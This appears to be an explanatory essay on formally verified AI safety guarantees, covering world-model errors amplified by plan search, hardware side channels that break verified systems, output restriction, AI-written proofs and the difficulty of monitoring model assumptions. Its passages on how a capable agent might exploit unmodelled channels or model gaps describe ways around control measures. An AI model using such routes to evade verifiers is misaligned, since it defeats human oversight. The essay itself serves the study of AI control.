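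A capable agent makes errors in the world model more dangerous because it searches for good plans. Suppose one in every 10,000 plans the model approves is a mistake, and these bad plans look especially profitable because the model omits one of their costs. An agent that picks an approved plan at random will hardly ever choose a bad one, but an agent that compares 50,000 approved plans has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one, and will probably choose it for its apparent profit. The error rate ε therefore depends on how hard the agent searches as well as on the world.

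The agent may also act through a channel that isn't in the model. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the hardware. In one such attack, a program reads the same row of memory so often that electrical interference changes the data in a neighbouring row, where the program has no permission to write. Tegmark and Omohundro would extend the proofs to the hardware and add sensors that erase secret keys if anyone tampers with it. That closes known channels but makes the model larger. Giving the AI fewer ways to act also helps. An AI whose only output each week is a number of boxes from 0 to 450 can send fewer than nine bits of information, which gives it little opportunity to persuade or hack anybody.

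The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), very much doubts that anyone could prove in advance that a general AI would stay close to its original goal, except for a fictitious design that needs an infeasible amount of computing. A verifier avoids part of this problem by checking each order instead of the AI's goals. But the paper also argues that guarantees are impossible for systems that interact with unpredictable and unknown environments, and checking orders doesn't make the environment better known.

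Dalrymple and colleagues give two replies to the claim that the world is too complex to model. The first is that an AI could endanger humanity only if it could reliably carry out complicated plans, which would require the world to be predictable enough to model well. But the AI's own predictions may be encoded in a neural network that nobody can audit, and an AI can cause an accident without predicting anything.

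Their second, better reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so that a regulator or a pharmacist can dispute them. A trial in a real hospital, however, can expose a factor that the model omits. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend using tests and proofs together.

Users may not accept the restriction even if it works. People value a general assistant partly because they don't have to say in advance what they will ask. ARIA gave up its planned demonstration after concluding that high-risk general AI would be openly available anyway, which suggests that this is a serious problem. Supporters can answer that hospitals and grid operators already buy specialised, certified equipment and might prefer an AI with a guarantee. But a guarantee on a hospital's own ordering program wouldn't protect the hospital from somebody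 else's unrestricted agent.

### Proof becomes cheap

In 2026 AI systems produced machine-checked proofs for mathematical problems that had been open for decades, and developers used the same ability to verify software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, the company's AI model, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Such work used to take experts years. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that the proofs ran to 180 million lines.

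Google DeepMind verified key security properties of the code behind Signal, an encrypted messaging service. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) report in *AlphaProof Code* that their agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof in Lean, a language whose checker accepts only valid steps. Kohli and Chaudhuri's (2026) announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, gives the total as "over three million". The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, or about one for every 250 lines of proof. These trusted lines contain the specifications and a model of how the processor carries out instructions.

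The effort required for proof had been a serious obstacle. Ammann points out that verified software withstood sustained attacks by security testers in an earlier American programme, even on a manned helicopter, but that the effort of verification scaled poorly with the size of the system. AI has removed much of the effort needed to establish the first premise, that the guarantee has a proof under the assumptions.

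Software is also an unusually favourable domain for the second premise. A processor's designers publish what each instruction should do, and factories then make chips to match, so the environment is built to fit the model. But the model covers only part of what keeps a message secret. In March 2025 senior US officials discussed air strikes in a Signal group to which one of them had added a journalist by mistake. The leak didn't involve a flaw in the encryption, so no proof about the encryption could have prevented it.

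### Checking the model against the world

Making proofs easier to produce helps indirectly with the second premise. Engineers can use a more complicated model, with late deliveries and several hospitals competing for the same stock, because they no longer have to construct the proof by hand. They can also ask an AI to find the weakest assumptions under which the proof still succeeds, so they have less to check. If new data show that an assumption is false, they may have a revised proof within days.

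AI can also help to write the model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could express scientific and practical knowledge as programs with explicit probabilities, which experts could then read and correct. ARIA is funding tools that show people hidden assumptions and awkward cases, and others that compare new observations with the model while a system runs. Ammann expects people to be needed most for this work, because as AI takes over the proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions.

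These tools should improve models, but they don't verify a model of the world the way Lean verifies a proof. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid without any data about patients, but engineers need that data to establish whether demand stays below 120 boxes. To show with 95% confidence that the hospital's model fails in fewer than one week in 52,000, they would need about 155,000 weeks without a failure, or 3,000 hospitals for a year. Even that assumes the hospitals' failures are independent, and a national shortage would affect them all at once.

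Better use of old records might shorten this wait, but simulating the weeks wouldn't, because a simulator contains only what its designers put into it. Ammann says that for scientific models, such as those of climate or epidemics, the aim may have to shift from correctness to consistency. A climate model could pass a consistency test and still predict the wrong temperature.

### Domains without roads

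Automated driving has the advantage of standardized roads and traffic laws. Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024), in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, call for a more general version of the ODD for systems that work elsewhere, such as in people's homes. A household robot may encounter a toy on the stairs, a visiting toddler or a resident who doesn't want it in the bedroom. Leahy and colleagues would widen the idea of an environment to include legal, ethical and social factors.

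They consider it unclear how anyone could verify that a system's model of its environment is correct. They also want methods that distinguish a system outside its operating envelope from one whose model misrepresents that envelope. Existing monitors were not designed to do this. In the hospital, the software counts boxes, so a week in which patients need 130 boxes is an obvious departure from the domain. But if a supplier sends half-strength tablets in the same boxes, every count still matches the model, and patients may run out of medicine while the software reports a full store.

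Leahy and colleagues suggest that a system should track its own verification and warn its users when changed conditions have weakened that verification. The hospital's system could do this only if someone had recorded that the proof depends on the strength of the tablets.

The care-home architecture that Bensalem and colleagues proposed in 2026 is a step towards this broader kind of domain, but it assumes that someone has already certified the domain. ARIA's supply-chain team instead began by asking workers how they do their jobs. This is slow, but a pharmacist interviewed this way would probably have mentioned the half-strength tablets.
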